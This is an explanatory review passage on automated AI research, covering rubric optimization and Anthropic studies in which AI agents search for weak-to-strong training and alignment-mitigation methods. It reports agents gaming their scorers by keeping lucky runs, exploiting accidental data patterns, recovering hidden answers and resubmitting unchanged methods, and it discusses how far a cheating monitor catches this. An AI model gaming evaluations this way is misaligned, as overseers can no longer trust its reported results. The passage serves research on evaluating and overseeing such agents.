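RubricArmor uses one model as the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, and a separate model as the verifier. A flaw that the shared model doesn't recognize will seldom appear in an attack, and the quality judge would probably not confirm it if it did. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can spread into the rubric. They repeated the process with five different models in the shared roles, and the rubrics improved every time, so the benefit doesn't depend on one particular model.

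MetaRubric has the most independent check on each revision. Even there, a flaw that the whole panel overlooks would remain.

These searches are also short. CARE's training set has 9,000 prompts and each step uses 96, so each prompt comes up only three or four times in 300 steps, and its rubric changes at most that often. The results don't show what hundreds of revisions under the same judge would do.

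### Rubrics that favour human writing

Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used human writing as an outside reference in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They removed one section from each of a set of well-written scientific papers and had language models write replacements of similar length. Other models comparing the two versions preferred the machine-written one in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. When they graded with rubrics written by a model, the machine-written version won every time. Training a model on such rubrics would reinforce the existing flaws in its prose.

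The team therefore searched for better instructions for writing rubrics. An instruction scored well if the resulting rubrics gave the human section higher marks than the model's section. The search ran for seven rounds and used 52 examples from 13 papers (eight for the search and five for validation). In each round, a language model read the current instruction and the cases where that instruction had failed, and proposed a revision, much as GEPA does.

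At the start, the human sections scored 4.2 points lower than the model's on the validation papers. In round five, the best of the search, they scored 2.76 points higher. Most of this change came from the model's average, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7 over the search, while the human average rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The early rubrics rewarded coverage, which favours a section that summarizes the whole paper, while the later ones rewarded careful selection and brevity.

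The search scores a rubric by the gap it produces between human and machine writing, so a rubric can score well by penalizing any sign of a machine author, whether or not that sign makes the writing worse. The team told the optimizer to avoid "superficial tells", but the scoring does not enforce this. A later check is fairly reassuring. Under the learned rubrics, well-written human papers beat GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, while poorly written ones beat it by only 0.37. A rubric that merely detected human authors would have produced similar gaps for both groups. Still, even the poorly written papers beat GPT-5.6, so superficial signs may explain some of the difference between human and machine scores.

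The team then trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the rubrics. They repeated the rubric search after each period of training, so that each new set of rubrics targeted the current model's weaknesses. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the training, gave the scores below on a scale where human writing gets 10.

| Model | First set of rubrics | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
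| Trained on the first set | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first and second sets | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

Training on the first set of rubrics raised the model's score above the human level on that set but lowered it sharply on the second. Some drop was likely because the search had built the second set to expose the trained model's faults, but the untrained model had scored 10.4 on the same rubrics, so training had introduced those faults. The second period of training repaired them. The third set is the fairest test because the model never trained on it, and its score there rose from 8.4 to 9.6.

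The researchers also preferred the trained model's writing in blind comparisons with the untrained model. They chose its version of sections from their own papers in 16 of 18 cases. In a parallel experiment with stories, they chose the trained model's version in 19 of 20. The samples are small, and the people judging had designed the method.

The rubrics in the story experiment also missed a change in sentence length. Training raised the model's average from 13.4 words per sentence to 27.1, compared with 17.1 in the human originals. The team added a second reward, which a short program computed from features such as sentence and paragraph length. This lowered the average to 19.7 words, and the rubric score was 8.2 with or without it.

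### Agents that search for training methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave AI agents control over much more than the rubric. They asked the agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. In the main experiment, the strong model had to learn to predict which of two chat replies people prefer.

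The measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 23% of the gap between the two, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 97%.

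In the study, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing findings, recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000. The agents could change the training data, the labels and the quantity that training maximized, so they were choosing objectives as well as settings. One method, which recovered 93%, rewarded the student for confident predictions that stayed the same when the two replies swapped places.

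The 97% was measured on the same test questions the agents used during their search. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the PGR each time, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge turned the test set into a validation set. The agents also gamed the scorer: some kept whichever of many training runs scored highest by chance, some relied on accidental patterns in the data instead of the teacher, and some recovered hidden answers. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the setup, the agents found new ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the team detected and disqualified the offending entries.

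Limiting the number of submissions did little to prevent gaming unless the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still gamed the scorer, since a capable agent can learn a lot from each well-chosen submission. But a limit of ten gives the agents so little feedback that much of the benefit of an automated search is lost. Wen and colleagues therefore left submissions unlimited and recommend testing the resulting methods on entirely new data.

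They did this with two of the best methods, adjusting only the settings. The top method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems, which was still double the human result. The second recovered 75% on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

The team also used Anthropic's production training system to try one method on Claude Sonnet 4. The method had recovered 78% on the chat data, but here it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They think they may have drawn too weak a signal from the model, since they tried only one simple way of reading its preferences.

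A method can fail on new data without having exploited anything, because it may use a real regularity that those data lack, just as a reward may suit only one learner. Methods that exploit accidental patterns and still pass a held-out test are more worrying for its designers. On the mathematics and coding data, such methods also did well on test problems that were harder or came from a different source, because those problems contained the same patterns. To catch an exploit, a held-out test has to differ from the search data in the feature that the method exploits, and the designers may not know what that feature is.

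### Independent audits of the winner

Chen, Wen and Kirchner put more effort into independent tests in a second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026. They had agents train small models to overcome ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and helping with harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours and typically tried 150 to 200 methods, each with about 30 minutes of training.

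Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator computed the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closed. It then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root, so that a method couldn't win by neglecting one benchmark. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a single share of zero makes the whole score zero.

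The share of the gap that the winning methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. As Chen and colleagues point out, the optimizer's curse inflates these scores, but probably only modestly. Suppose 150 equally good methods each raise a model from 50% to 80% on four benchmarks with 200 questions each. Luck would make the top scorer look about 3.7 points better than it is, which is 7.5% of the 50-point gap.

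The winners then faced three further checks:

- A held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw. The method with the highest search score beat the untrained model on all ten failures.
- Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and length of conversation.
- Larger models, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The methods still improved the held-out scores when the researchers applied them to these models.

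For the second and third checks, Chen and colleagues picked whichever of the leading methods had the best held-out score. Those scores are therefore no longer an independent test of the chosen methods. The researchers did not use Petri to select anything in this part of the study, so the Petri results are better evidence.

Behaviour in the Petri audit, which was not part of the evaluator, also tended to improve as benchmark scores rose over the range the agents searched. This is unusually direct evidence against the worry that a stronger search mainly finds exploits. But the breadth of the evaluator seems to have been important, since results did not generalize when the agents optimized a single benchmark. In another variation, the agents could submit only methods that a judge considered novel. The winning method for sycophancy scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the winner without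 this requirement but did worse in the Petri audit, so choosing the method with the highest benchmark score could still select the wrong one.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, as cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported winner. The 2.4% should be treated as a minimum, since Claude Opus 4.8 had to confirm each case. In a test from *Aligning Autoresearch*, the same model found on average only 55% of the commands agents had used to cheat. But picking out individual commands is harder than flagging a whole attempt. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their reasoning.

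All three checks could miss problems that the benchmarks didn't cover. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out tests and audit scenarios with the same mechanism as the benchmarks. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure, so a method could pass every check and leave a model just as willing to lie when instructed to. Nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. In a separate stress test, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

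The check for lost abilities was also quite loose. It covered mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and a method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. The mathematics test had 200 problems, so a method that lowered the score from 70% to 58% would have passed. A revised version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability instead of "preserving" it.

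The researchers also tried a search on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours to find training data that would improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This time, Petri scores guided the search, so the 65% is the best of many attempts on the same measure the search was optimizing. A fair comparison with the released model would need an audit that neither the search nor the production training had used.
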